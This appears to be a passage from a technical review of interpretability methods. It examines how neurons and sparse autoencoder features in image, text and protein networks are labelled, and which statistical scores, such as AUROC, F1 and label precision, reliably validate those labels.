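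Activation strength can still provide information that these rates do not. Neuron 43 had a median activation of 8.08 on central reservations and 3.60 on other images. The group's statistical analysis accounts for this by using the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares the ranks of the activations in the two sets. Nineteen of the 20 labels passed at *p* < 0.05, all except "building".

A small *p*-value shows that the AUROC is probably above 0.5, but not how far above. If *m* is the number of images for the label and *n* the number of other images, the test's *z*-score can be converted, ignoring ties, with

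AUROC = 0.5 + |*z*| × √((*m* + *n* + 1) / (12*mn*)).

This gives about 0.89 for "cross_walk", 0.78 for "central_reservation" and 0.60 for "slope". "Slope" passed the test with *p* = 0.02, but a slope image would activate its neuron more strongly than another image only three times in five. "Cross_walk" does much better, although neuron 1 also responds to some street scenes without a crosswalk.

### Error margins

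Dalal and colleagues wrote the error-margin paper because of the high false alarm rates. A labelled neuron's *error margin* is its false alarm rate at a given cut-off, and they used cut-offs of 0%, 20%, 40% and 60% of the neuron's maximum activation. They measured the margins on images from the search, then checked them on 1,050 images from ADE20K. Paid workers marked which of the concepts appeared in each ADE20K image, so the non-examples in this set did not depend on search terms.

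At a cut-off of 20% of its maximum activation, the neuron labelled "buffet" had a false alarm rate of 25.8% on ADE20K, compared with 12.4% on the search images. The paper compares the two collections for 33 labels, some of them assigned to groups of neurons. The rate was higher on ADE20K for 5 labels at a cut-off of zero, 5 at 20%, 15 at 40% and 18 at 60%. The margins therefore held for most labels at low cut-offs, where they are too large to be of much use, but failed for about half the labels at high cut-offs.

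The group nevertheless concluded that the error estimates hold on ADE20K or even improve. They first used a Mann–Whitney test for each label and cut-off to check whether activity was lower on ADE20K. They then compared the two sets of rates with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences lean in one direction. But they ran this second test only on the rows that were significant in the first, whereas a fair test would have used all 33. Selecting rows with a test for a decrease, and then testing those rows for a decrease, favours the result the group hoped for.

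Even the selected rows give mixed support. At the 60% cut-off, 11 of the 23 rows had a higher false alarm rate on ADE20K. The appendix gives *p* = 0.058 for this group, but the main text reports it as below 0.05. The rows selected at 40% include "cross_walk", whose false alarm rate rose from 1.5% on the search images to 9.8% on ADE20K.

### From a false alarm rate to the share of wrong detections

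The error margin of 12.4% for "buffet" is not the share of wrong detections, although Dalal and colleagues read it that way. That share is one minus label precision, which Bayes' rule links to the error margin. If *h* is the hit rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *b* the base rate, then

label precision = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With *h* = 0.836, *f* = 0.124 and a base rate of 1%, label precision is only about 6%. It may be even lower, because *h* is the hit rate at a cut-off of zero, and the hit rate at 20% of the maximum cannot be higher.

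The paper's interpretation is correct only if *b* / (1 − *b*) is at least (1 − *f*) / *h*. With these figures, at least 51% of all images would have to show a buffet.

Their ADE20K figures also contradict the reading, without any assumption about the base rate. The percentages for "buffet" correspond to 887 images without a buffet, so at most 163 of the 1,050 have one. The neuron exceeded 20% of its maximum on 229 of the 887. Even if it also did so on all 163 images with a buffet, 229 of its 392 detections, or 58%, would be wrong.

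A higher cut-off would help, but the paper gives hit rates only for a cut-off of zero. At 60% of the maximum, the false alarm rate for "buffet" was 0.8% on the search images and 1.8% on ADE20K. If the hit rate stayed at 83.6%, which is very unlikely, the label precision at a base rate of 1% would be 51% on the search images and 32% on ADE20K. Using the error margins in practice would require the hit rate at the same cut-off and an estimate of how common the concept is.

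### Groups of neurons

The error-margin paper has a more useful result for groups of neurons. Four neurons had labels that mentioned skyscrapers, and a detection counted only when all the neurons in a chosen set were active at once.

| Neurons that must all be active | Hit rate, cut-off 0 | False alarm rate, cut-off 0 | Hit rate / false alarm rate | False alarm rate, cut-off 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
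| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% | 1.8 | 21.9% |
| 22, 54 | 97.2% | 47.4% | 2.0 | 7.9% |
| 22, 54, 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% | 3.3 | 3.0% |
| 22, 26, 54, 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% | 6.2 | 0.9% |

Adding a neuron to the set can never raise the hit rate or the false alarm rate. The method works because the neurons agree more often on skyscrapers than on other images, so the false alarm rate falls faster. By Bayes' rule, when the set is active, the odds that an image shows a skyscraper are multiplied by the ratio of the hit rate to the false alarm rate, so this ratio measures the gain. Neuron 26 contributes a lot, even though its own label, "skyscraper, river", narrowly failed the 80% rule with a hit rate of 77.7%.

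Neurons 22, 54 and 63 share some of their false alarms. If their false alarms were independent, all three would be active together on 20% of the other images, but they are active together on 29.1%. Some of the shared false alarms may be on images of tall buildings that the image search returned for another label.

If 1% of images contain a skyscraper, requiring all four neurons to be active raises label precision from about 2% for neuron 22 alone to about 6%, but misses about one skyscraper in five. On ADE20K, the four were active together on only 3.0% of images without a skyscraper. With the same hit rate and base rate, that would give a label precision of 21%.

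### The defence of the thresholds

In their 2023 appendix, the group support their choice of cut-offs with earlier trials on an incompletely trained network. They formed the positive and negative sets in four ways, such as splitting the images at 50% of the maximum activation or counting any activation as positive. The choice made little difference to how often the resulting labels activated the neurons, which encouraged the group to use more selective cut-offs. They warn that these trials were preliminary and not fully rigorous.

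The group has since defended the 80% and 20% cut-offs as a best guess that keeps clear examples in the positive set and reduces false positives. This is a reasonable argument for the search, which needs two contrasting sets of images, but it doesn't justify accepting a label at a hit rate of 80% rather than 60% or 95%. If a neuron is active on 85% of other images, even an unrelated label can pass an 80% threshold. The threshold is also the same regardless of the number of test images, although a smaller test set gives a wider confidence interval around the hit rate.

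### The same design with text

Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025), in *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, applied the 80% rule to a text classifier. They trained an LSTM, a network that reads words in sequence, to sort news items into four categories: world, sports, business and science/technology. Its last hidden layer also had 64 neurons. For each neuron, they collected the items that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activated it to at most 20%. They took the words most typical of the strong set, removed those also common in the weak set, and matched the rest to nouns in WordNet, a lexical database, which produced labels for 53 neurons.

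For each neuron, the language model GPT-4 then wrote 20 sentences containing the concepts and 20 without them. On half of the sentences, 31 of the 53 labels had a hit rate of at least 80%. On the other half, 25 of those 31 reached 80% again. The second round helps screen out labels that passed the first by luck. But each hit rate is based on only ten sentences, so one sentence changes it by ten percentage points.

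False alarm rates for the 25 labels were between 10% and 40%, lower than for most of the image neurons. But seven of the 25 neurons have some version of the label "iraq, gaza_strip, baghdad". These neurons may respond to world news in general. That would show up only if some of the sentences without those place names were about other world news.

The *z*-scores and the rates for these labels can't both describe the same sentences. The *z*-score is −3.78 for 20 of the 25 neurons. With ten sentences on each side, this is the value for complete separation, where every sentence with the concepts activates the neuron more than every sentence without them (−50 / √175 = −3.78). But for 15 of the 20, at least one sentence with the concepts fell below the cut-off and at least one without them exceeded it, so the activations must have overlapped.

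### Tests on generated images

*CoSy* replaces the image search with a text-to-image model, usually Stable Diffusion XL, which generates a set of images from a prompt containing the label. It records the unit's activations on these images and on control images, normally the validation set of the dataset the network was trained on. It then computes two scores: the AUROC, and the difference between the two mean activations divided by the standard deviation on the control images. Because both scores use the control images, a unit gets no credit for being active on almost everything, whereas neuron 43 did under the 80% rule.

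A network may respond differently to generated pictures and photographs. In the Kansas State study, most of the example crosswalk pictures that failed to activate neuron 1 were computer-generated. CoSy compared real and generated pictures of 50 ImageNet classes in each of four networks, using output neurons, which are trained to respond to a known class. The generated pictures activated these neurons slightly more strongly on average. Output neurons had an average AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99 with correct labels, and between 0.44 and 0.49 with randomly chosen ones.

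These checks show that CoSy can distinguish a correct label from an arbitrary one. This is an easy case, because few methods would give a "coffee mug" neuron the label "submarine". A plausible but wrong label is harder to detect, partly because a generated picture of a concept is likely to include its usual surroundings.

The developers also compared labelling methods on hidden neurons in six networks. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, labels from INVERT had an average AUROC of 0.96 and labels from CLIP-Dissect 0.95. Labels from MILAN, which writes free-form descriptions of the image regions that most activate a unit, averaged 0.44. INVERT has an advantage because it chooses labels by AUROC, but it scored only 0.73 on DINO ViT-S/8, a network trained without class labels, where CLIP-Dissect scored 0.95. MILAN's descriptions include "white areas" and "nothing", which a text-to-image model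 can hardly draw, so poor generated images may partly explain its low scores.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, use generated pictures to reject individual labels. Their method, SIEVE, works as follows.

1. **Select** neurons with a clear preference. A neuron qualifies if the 99th percentile of its activations on the probing set is more than ten times the median.
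2. **Propose labels** from its 20 strongest images. SIEVE crops each image to the most active region, sorts the crops into clusters, and uses CLIP to pick the two best-fitting concepts for each cluster.
3. **Test each label** on pictures generated from it. The activation rate is the share of these pictures on which the neuron exceeds its own top 1% cut-off, measured on the probing set.

Neuron 162 in a ResNet-18 had two labels proposed from the images that activated it most strongly, and those images appeared to support both equally well. In the test, pictures generated for "small round beards" had an activation rate of 0.26, while pictures for "curly dense coat" had a rate of 0.98. Ji and colleagues conclude that the beard label is probably wrong and the coat label right.

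The 0.98 is much stronger evidence than the 95.5% for "central_reservation", because neuron 162 exceeds its cut-off on only 1% of ordinary images, whereas neuron 43 was active on most of them. The 0.26 is low, but it is still 26 times the neuron's usual rate, so it doesn't show that the neuron is unrelated to beards.

The fixed cut-off also makes label precision easy to estimate. The neuron is active on 1% of the probing set, so precision is the hit rate times the base rate, divided by 0.01. If 0.5% of the images showed a curly coat and the hit rate of 0.98 carried over to photographs, 49% of the activations would be on images of curly coats. If only 0.1% of the images showed one, about 10% would be.

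SIEVE discards labels whose activation rates are below the mean for all proposed labels, rather than using a fixed threshold, and then recalculates the mean for the labels that remain. Whether a label is kept therefore depends on the other labels' rates, and the final mean is always higher than the first unless all the rates are the same. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Ji and colleagues report a final mean of 86.3%, about 1.5 times the 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect. Without the verification step, SIEVE's mean was 72.9%, about 1.3 times CLIP-Dissect's. This second comparison is a better measure of the relative quality of the proposals, assuming that CLIP-Dissect's labels did not go through the same filter.

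The test depends on the quality of the generated images. Ji and colleagues also tried SIEVE on a network trained on satellite images, which differ from the generated ones in perspective and texture. SIEVE's mean activation rate was 75.5%, compared with 84.4% for a network of the same design trained on Places. CLIP-Dissect's mean also fell, from 56.9% to 43.2%. A low activation rate can therefore mean either that the label is wrong or that the text-to-image model cannot generate the concept as it appears in the network's own data.

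## Labels from annotated text, games and protein sequences

Many texts and biological sequences come with a record of what they contain, so researchers can find concept examples without searching for or generating images. Some sentence collections give the dictionary sense of a word, protein databases mark which stretch of a protein binds a metal, and the moves of a chess game determine where every piece stands. In a network that processes sequences, a unit has one activation for each token or, in a protein, for each *residue* (one amino acid in the chain). The units are often sparse autoencoder features, which are zero at nearly every position.

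### Scoring tokens or whole passages

If the annotations mark single tokens, researchers can treat each token as one input, as in the "bridge" example of Helff and colleagues. If the annotations mark only whole passages, researchers have to reduce each passage's activations to one number, usually the maximum or the mean.

Taking a feature's maximum activation over an input suits concepts that a single word can show to be present, but it makes a sparse feature look much less sparse. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes an autoencoder for a protein network in which exactly 64 of 16,384 features, or 0.39%, are active at each residue. If activations were spread evenly across features and independently across residues, a given feature would be active at one or more residues in 69% of 300-residue proteins. Real activations cluster,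 so the true share is probably lower, but a longer input still gives a feature more chances to be active. An unrelated feature can therefore look selective for a concept just because the concept examples are longer than the non-examples.

The mean has the opposite weakness. A feature with an activation of 20 on one token in a 200-token passage and zero on the rest has a mean of 0.1, the same as a feature with an activation of 0.1 on every token. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) uses the mean for Evo 2, a network trained on genomes. It averages each of 32,768 features over all the tokens in a region of DNA, including any flanking DNA, and looks for features with higher averages in the annotated regions. This can miss a feature that responds only to a short element.

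Labelling tokens rather than passages also changes the base rate. If half the 200-token passages in a probing set mention a bridge, each in a single token, the base rate is 50% by passage and 0.25% by token. Label precision and AUPRC from the two designs are therefore not comparable.

### Expert units

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, scored whole sentences. They built 1,641 concepts from a collection of sentences, each labelled with the dictionary sense of one keyword, such as "note" meaning a reminder. Each concept had 100 to 1,000 concept examples and 100 to 1,000 non-examples. The non-examples did not contain the keyword for 1,344 "sense" concepts, and used it with a different meaning for the other 297, the "homograph" concepts.

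Suau and colleagues measured a neuron's response to a sentence as its maximum activation over the tokens. They scored each neuron by average precision, an estimate of AUPRC, so they needed no activation cut-off. They called a neuron an *expert unit* for a concept if its score reached the acceptance threshold.

They chose the threshold by trying values from 0.5 upwards. For each value, they measured the share of concepts for which a network had at least one expert, and checked how well this share predicted the network's results on standard language tests. The predictions were best at 0.997 for sense concepts and 0.985 for homographs. At these thresholds, GPT-2 Large had an expert for 202 sense concepts (15%) but only 10 homographs (3%), even though the threshold for homographs was lower. A neuron that responds to the word "note" in any meaning can pass the sense test but not the homograph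 test, so many of the experts may respond to words more than to meanings.

The share of concepts with an expert had an average squared correlation of 0.833 with the test results, compared with 0.408 for the size of the network. But each correlation covers at most five networks, and Suau and colleagues chose the thresholds that maximised it. They found nearly the same thresholds when they split the language tests at random, so the values do not depend on particular tests, but they may not hold for other networks. Like Network Dissection's 0.04, these thresholds are for comparing networks, and the label of a neuron at 0.98 may be as justified as that of one at 0.997.

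At a looser threshold of 0.95, the median sense concept had seven experts among the 221,184 units of RoBERTa Large. Each expert by itself separated sentences with the concept from those without it well, but its label would be less precise in ordinary text, where the concept is much rarer. In one demonstration, forcing the 50 best experts for "football" to be active made GPT-2 Large continue a text about language models with mentions of shooting, throwing and catching.

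### Written descriptions compared with labelled examples

A sparse autoencoder can have far more features than people could examine by hand, so researchers often ask a language model to read texts that activate a feature and describe what they have in common. Some then check the description by having a model use it to predict the feature's activations. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well features detect the concepts named in their descriptions.

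They used two of Google's open language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and published autoencoders for two layers of each. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the published feature descriptions. GPT-4o mini wrote passages containing each concept, and the Gemma models supplied most of the non-examples by answering ordinary instructions. Each concept had 144 training passages, half of them concept examples, and about 72 test passages. The test passages included harder non-examples, which used a word related to the concept in a different sense.

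Wu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a feature for a concept. The first was to take the feature that the description belonged to, and the second was to take the feature with the highest AUROC on the 144 training passages. The table gives the AUROC on the test passages for both methods and for two detectors that do not use the autoencoder.

| Detector | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Mean |
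|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature with the matching description | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.695 |
| Feature with the best AUROC in training | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.917 |
| Classifier using word counts | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| Difference between mean activations | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |

The last detector subtracts the layer's average activations on non-examples from those on concept examples and uses the result as a direction.

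A feature whose description matched the concept ranked a random concept example above a random non-example only 70% of the time. Choosing the feature by AUROC instead raised this to 92%, with the same autoencoders and test passages. The autoencoders therefore usually had a feature that could detect the concept, but a different feature had the matching description. Wu and colleagues think this is partly because automatic descriptions tend to name individual words and miss more abstract patterns.

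The AUROC of 0.917 is less impressive given that the word-count classifier, which uses nothing from inside the network, reaches 0.914. Wu and colleagues note that this classifier exploits statistical regularities in generated text. A feature could exploit them too. Different models wrote the concept examples and most of the non-examples, so a feature might even respond to differences in the models' writing. The high score also doesn't show that the concept is the best name for the chosen feature, because the search started from the concept rather than from the feature.

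Wu and colleagues define a passage's score as the maximum over tokens when they introduce the task, but as the mean when they present the results. The mean would disadvantage features that are active on only a few tokens.

Wu and colleagues also tested the features at a more realistic base rate, adding 3,600 non-examples so that only about 1% of the passages showed the concept. The mean F1 of the features with matching descriptions fell from 0.74 to 0.28, and that of the difference in means fell from 0.92 to 0.75. The 0.74 was already poor, because they set each detector's cut-off to maximise F1, and a detector that marks every passage as positive scores 0.67 on an evenly split set.

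Better detection did not give better control over what the models wrote. When Wu and colleagues added features to the models' activations to make the models write about a concept, those chosen by AUROC scored 0.157 out of 2, slightly below the 0.165 for those chosen by description.

### Separation between several concepts

AxBench compares one concept with everything else, so it can't show whether a unit that responds to several concepts responds differently to each. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured how much a unit's activations differ between all the concepts in a dataset, such as world, sports, business and science in a collection of news items.

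They first took the 80 units with the highest mean activation for each concept and calculated how many of these units the concepts shared. For parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% in Gemma-2-2B itself and about 18% in an autoencoder with 16,000 features. But a shared unit could still distinguish two concepts if its activation differed between them, for example if it were 50 for sports and 100 for business.

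Their *separability score* takes this into account. For each of *k* concepts, they estimate the distribution *f*ᵢ of the unit's activations. With *H* for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, the score is

√( [*H*(mixture of all *f*ᵢ) − average *H*(*f*ᵢ)] / log₂ *k* ).

The score is 0 if all the distributions are the same, because the mixture is then no more spread out than each one, and 1 if none of them overlap. Fereidouni and colleagues average the score over all the units in a layer.

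In Gemma-2-2B, the average score ranged from 0.308 to 0.405 across five datasets. In an autoencoder with 65,000 features, it ranged from 0.446 to 0.709. Because the scores are square roots, they look higher than the information they represent. On the news items, the averages were 0.366 for the network and 0.709 for the autoencoder. Identifying one of four equally common categories takes 2 bits. A unit with a score of 0.366 supplies 0.27 bits, and one with a score of 0.709 supplies 1.0 bit, enough to narrow four categories to two.

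Some of the increase may come from a rule for rarely active units, which automatically gives a unit a score of 1 if all its activations belong to one concept. A feature that is active on only two news items, both about sports, would count as perfectly separated. Between autoencoders of the same width, the one with fewer active features scored higher on every dataset. This could reflect better separation, the rule or both.

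The rule also implies that zeros do not count as activations. If so, a feature that is active on half of sports items and 1% of business items, and equally strong in both when active, would score low for those two concepts even though its activity is a good sign of sports. The score does predict how selectively researchers can remove a concept by suppressing activations, with a correlation of 0.77 across networks and datasets. But it is an average over a layer, so it can't justify a label for any particular unit.

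### Board positions and protein annotations

The labels for generated passages depend on whether GPT-4o mini followed its instructions. Board games provide labels without this uncertainty. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) mentions chess and Othello as settings where researchers have compared features with known game states. Karvonen and colleagues developed this approach and took their labels from the true state of the board. The moves determine that state, so a program can check whether, say, a white knight is on a given square at every point in every game. A feature's misses and false alarms therefore can't come from labelling errors. But the program can only check properties that someone has defined, so a feature for a vaguer idea, such as an exposed king, may have no label to match.

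Simon and Zou used protein annotations in a similar way. They studied a small version of ESM-2, a network that learns from protein sequences by filling in hidden amino acids. For each of its six layers, they trained a sparse autoencoder that turned 320 neurons into 10,240 features. They compared the features with annotations in Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part of a large protein database.

1. **Sample 50,000 proteins** and split them into two halves, one for finding labels and one for testing them.
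2. **Keep the concepts with enough examples**, meaning more than 10 separate annotated regions or more than 1,500 residues in the first half. This left 433 concepts, including binding sites and *domains*, which are stretches of a protein with their own structure or function.
3. **Scale each feature** so that its highest activation is 1.
4. **Try five activation cut-offs**, at 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and keep the one with the best F1 for each feature and concept.
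5. **Accept the label** if F1 is above 0.5 in both halves.

Their F1 combines label precision, the share of active residues that lie in the concept, with hit rate, the share of domains in which the feature is active on at least one correct residue. They count hits by domain because many features are narrower than the annotations. Feature 7653, for example, is active on two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain and nowhere else. These domains are hundreds of residues long, so its hit rate by residue is 0.011, which gives an F1 of 0.02. When hits are counted by domain, its hit rate and F1 are both 1.

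This is a sensible way to find features related to a domain, but the label "tyrosine recombinase domain" doesn't describe where in the domain the feature is active. The F1 threshold of 0.5 also accepts features that are broader than their labels. With a hit rate of 1, label precision only has to exceed one third, so nearly two thirds of the active residues can lie outside the concept. Three features received the label for a barrel-shaped part of TonB-dependent receptors, a family of transport proteins. One had an F1 of 0.998 and was specific to these receptors. The others, with F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611, also responded to barrels in other proteins. If the feature with the lowest F1 was active in every receptor barrel, its label precision was 44%.

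Up to 2,548 features in a layer were labelled, and the features matched up to 143 concepts. At most 46 of the original neurons in a layer were, for 15 concepts. The gap is smaller as a share of units, at 25% of features and 14% of neurons. It may also partly reflect the five cut-offs, because Simon and Zou scaled each neuron's values between its lowest and highest. The cut-offs may fit a neuron poorly if most of its values lie near the middle of that range.

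A control experiment gives stronger evidence that the labels reflect what ESM-2 learned. When Simon and Zou shuffled the network's weights and trained new autoencoders on it, no feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept. Hundreds of features still matched individual amino acids, which an autoencoder can recover from the input even when the network has learned nothing.

### Newer biological networks

Several studies from 2026 apply similar methods to other networks, but their counts depend heavily on the rule for accepting a label. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model trained to fold proteins and answer questions about what they do. The candidate labels for its features covered 562 concepts for residues and 8,714 for whole proteins, far more than for InterPLM. In one version of the model, 13.7% of features received a label, compared with 1.1% for an untrained autoencoder. If 1.1% is the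 rate at which the rule accepts labels without any learning by the autoencoder, about one in twelve of the model's labels could have arisen that way. Most of the labelled features detected a protein family or domain and were active on only a few residues of each member, much like feature 7653.

The paper also replaced the model's internal values with the autoencoder's reconstructions. On 300 proteins, the F1 score of the model's answers about protein function fell only from 0.781 to 0.774. The features together therefore preserve nearly all the information needed for these answers, but this doesn't show that the answers depend on any one labelled feature.

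*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) labels features of Geneformer, a network trained on gene activity in single cells. Of 82,525 features across 18 layers, 52.4% had at least one significant association with an entry in five biological databases. The acceptance threshold was a false discovery rate below 0.05, so at most about 5% of the accepted associations should be due to chance. This threshold sets no minimum strength, so a feature can pass with a weak association, as with the significance test for "slope" in the Kansas State study. The 52.4% is therefore not comparable with the 13.7% for RumiFold.

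Related proteins can make labels look more general than they are. Simon and Zou split their proteins at random, so near-identical proteins could end up in both halves. A feature that activates on one large family might then appear to detect a function. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026), which also studies ESM-2, reduces this problem by using at most one protein from each large family of near-identical sequences.

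Laboratory data provide a check independent of the annotations. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* matches features with annotated functions, such as binding ATP, and examines mutations that change one amino acid. Proteins lost more function in experiments when the mutation pushed a matched feature below its normal activation at more positions. This is evidence that the features track something biologically important, but it is weaker evidence for the specific labels, because a feature that responded to important residues of any kind might show the same pattern.

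### Features without an entry

Swiss-Prot concepts account for fewer than 20% of InterPLM's features across layers. Some of the rest respond to patterns that biologists recognise but Swiss-Prot does not record. Feature 8386, for example, detects a type of helix built from repeats of six amino acids. Annotation is slow, and *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that a leading database of short protein motifs had only about 350 entries in 2025. An unlabelled feature may therefore either respond to something nobody has annotated or be meaningless. Simon and Zou had the language model Claude describe 1,200 features, and Claude's predictions of the features' activations on new proteins had a median correlation of 0.72 with the real values.

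Missing annotations can also make the measured precision of a correct label too low, because a correct detection counts as a false alarm if the annotation is absent. Feature 939 is active on one amino acid in a motif called the Nudix box. Only one of the proteins that activated it strongly had no Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot, and another database, InterPro, lists the motif in that protein. Each apparent false alarm needs a check like this, because otherwise any wrong label could be defended by assuming that the database is incomplete. Another feature seemed to mark unannotated binding sites, but Simon and Zou say that further work would have to confirm them.

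### Concepts split over several features

A concept can also end up matched to no feature because several features each cover part of it. Suppose a concept covers 1,000 residues, and three features are each active on a different 300 of them and nowhere else. Each feature has a per-residue hit rate of 0.3 and an F1 of 0.46, so none would pass an F1 threshold of 0.5. Together they cover 900 residues, with an F1 of 0.95.

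*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) addresses this by matching each concept with a small set of features. Its algorithm adds features one at a time, searching for the combination that best reproduces the annotation, and scores the whole set by F1. Pooling the activations of several narrow features raises the hit rate. The Kansas State group instead requires all the neurons in a set to be active at once, which lowers the false alarm rate.

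Simon and Zou count hits by domain, which hides this kind of splitting. Their best layer had 2,548 labelled features for at most 143 concepts, or about 18 per concept. In one group of features for kinases, a family of enzymes, three features were active on different parts of the same binding region. Each can get credit for the whole region, so a shared label doesn't show which part each feature responds to.

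Sparse probing, which Gurnee and colleagues applied to language models in 2023, measures how widely a concept is spread across units. It trains a classifier to detect the concept using only a fixed number of units. If accuracy with one unit is nearly as high as with many, a single unit may be enough to detect the concept. If accuracy rises steeply as the number of units increases, the information is spread over several units, and the concept's name is a better label for the combination than for any one unit.

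## Testing the scores on units whose function is known

An acceptance threshold is only as reliable as the score it is applied to. Researchers cannot check a score on an ordinary hidden unit because they do not know the correct label, so they test scores on units whose function they already know, such as the output neurons in a classifier's final layer.

### A common form for 19 methods

Oikarinen and colleagues took 19 published ways of evaluating labels and wrote each as a function of the two lists in the labelling procedure: the unit's activations (the *activation vector*) and the marks showing where the concept is present (the *concept vector*). They call this framework NeuronEval. The methods differ in the function, the source of the concept vector, the probing set, and whether each vector entry stands for a whole input, a token or a pixel.

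Some familiar checks measure either label precision or the hit rate, but not both. Human raters usually look at the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and judge whether the label fits them. This measures label precision at a high activation cut-off, but the raters never see inputs that show the concept and leave the unit inactive. The Kansas State group's 80% rule measures only the hit rate.

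Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary neuron that is active only on pets. The probing set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Label precision | Hit rate | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Label precision is perfect for "animal" as well as "pet", since every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. The hit rate is perfect for "dog" and "cat", since the neuron activates on every picture of a dog or a cat. Someone could therefore accept a label that is too broad by relying on label precision alone, or one that is too narrow by relying on the hit rate alone.

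### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two general tests. Both start from a unit and the concept vector of its correct label.

- **The missing-labels test** changes each one in the concept vector to a zero with probability 0.5, which imitates a label that is too narrow.
- **The extra-labels test** changes random zeros to ones until there are about twice as many ones, which imitates a label that is too broad.

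A good score should fall in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues scaled every score from 0 to 1 and counted any fall of more than 0.001. To pass, a score had to fall by that much on over 90% of units in each test. They used real units from eight settings, including image classifiers and GPT-2, and simulated units that match a concept perfectly. The table gives the share of real units on which the main scores fell, but the verdicts are based on the simulated units as well. The "reversed" scores predict the unit from the concept.

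| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | passes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | passes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | passes |
| AUPRC, reversed | 96% | 99% | passes |
| AUPRC | 99% | 96% | borderline |
| AUROC | 53% | 100% | accepts narrow labels |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | accepts narrow labels |
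| Hit rate | 46% | 100% | accepts narrow labels |
| AUROC, reversed | 95% | 59% | accepts broad labels |
| Label precision | 99% | 0% | accepts broad labels |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | fails both |
| Rank correlation | 64% | 49% | fails both |

Unreversed AUPRC fails only in the simulation where the concept covers half the inputs. Doubling the labels there marks nearly every input, so almost any unit has near-perfect label precision. The hit rate's 46% is close to the 50% expected by chance, because deleting labels at random does not change the hit rate on average.

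Several of the failing scores are in regular use. INVERT and CoSy use AUROC, and Helff and colleagues pick features by mean activation difference. The Kansas State group's "coverage" is the same measure as accuracy. Gale and colleagues preferred informedness, which is balanced accuracy rescaled, and balanced accuracy fell on only 64% of units in the missing-labels test.

Random changes imitate real mistakes only crudely, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on an ImageNet classifier with broader and narrower classes from WordNet. Correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and reversed AUPRC again passed, while AUROC and label precision failed.

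### Why rare concepts cause most failures

Suppose 100 of 100,000 images show a concept, and a unit is active on exactly those 100. Deleting half the labels leaves 50 concept examples, and the unit is still active on all of them. The other 50 images that activate it now count as false alarms, but they are only 0.05% of the 99,950 non-examples, so AUROC drops from 1 to 0.99975. IoU drops from 1 to 0.5, because it leaves out the 99,900 images where the unit is inactive and the concept is absent.

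The simulations show the same pattern. The table gives how much each score drops on average when half the labels of a perfectly matching unit are removed, with correlation rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Share of inputs with the concept | AUROC | Accuracy | Correlation | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | 0.166 | 0.250 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.026 | 0.050 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.0025 | 0.0050 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
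| 0.1% | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The real units behaved similarly. In a collection of bird photographs where every concept appeared in at least 5% of images, AUROC passed the missing-labels test on every unit. On ImageNet, where each class makes up 0.1% of the images, it passed on only 21% of final-layer units when the score had to fall by at least 0.001, and on 78% when it had to fall by at least 0.0001. But AUROC would fail any fixed requirement if the concept were rare enough. This is a serious problem for sparse autoencoder features, which are active on few inputs by design.

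Insensitivity to missing labels can also be useful, for example in CoSy, where some control images show the concept but count as non-examples. These images hardly affect AUROC, but for the same reason AUROC can't be used to detect a label that is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring the hit rate on generated inputs and label precision on ordinary ones, then combining the two into an F1 score.

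### Ranking correct and incorrect labels

Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also measured how well each score identifies correct labels. Most of the units were final-layer neurons of image classifiers and GPT-2. The rest came from networks trained to detect annotated properties of birds, such as wing colour. The researchers paired every unit with every candidate label, ranked all the pairs together by score, and computed the AUPRC of the ranking. An AUPRC of 1 means that every correct pair ranks above every incorrect one, and random scores give an AUPRC near 0. The table shows averages over ten settings.

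| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.867 |
| AUPRC, reversed | 0.841 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.814 |
| Hit rate | 0.804 |
| AUROC, reversed | 0.765 |
| AUROC | 0.757 |
| Accuracy | 0.722 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.695 |
| AUPRC | 0.690 |
| Label precision | 0.672 |
| Rank correlation | 0.085 |

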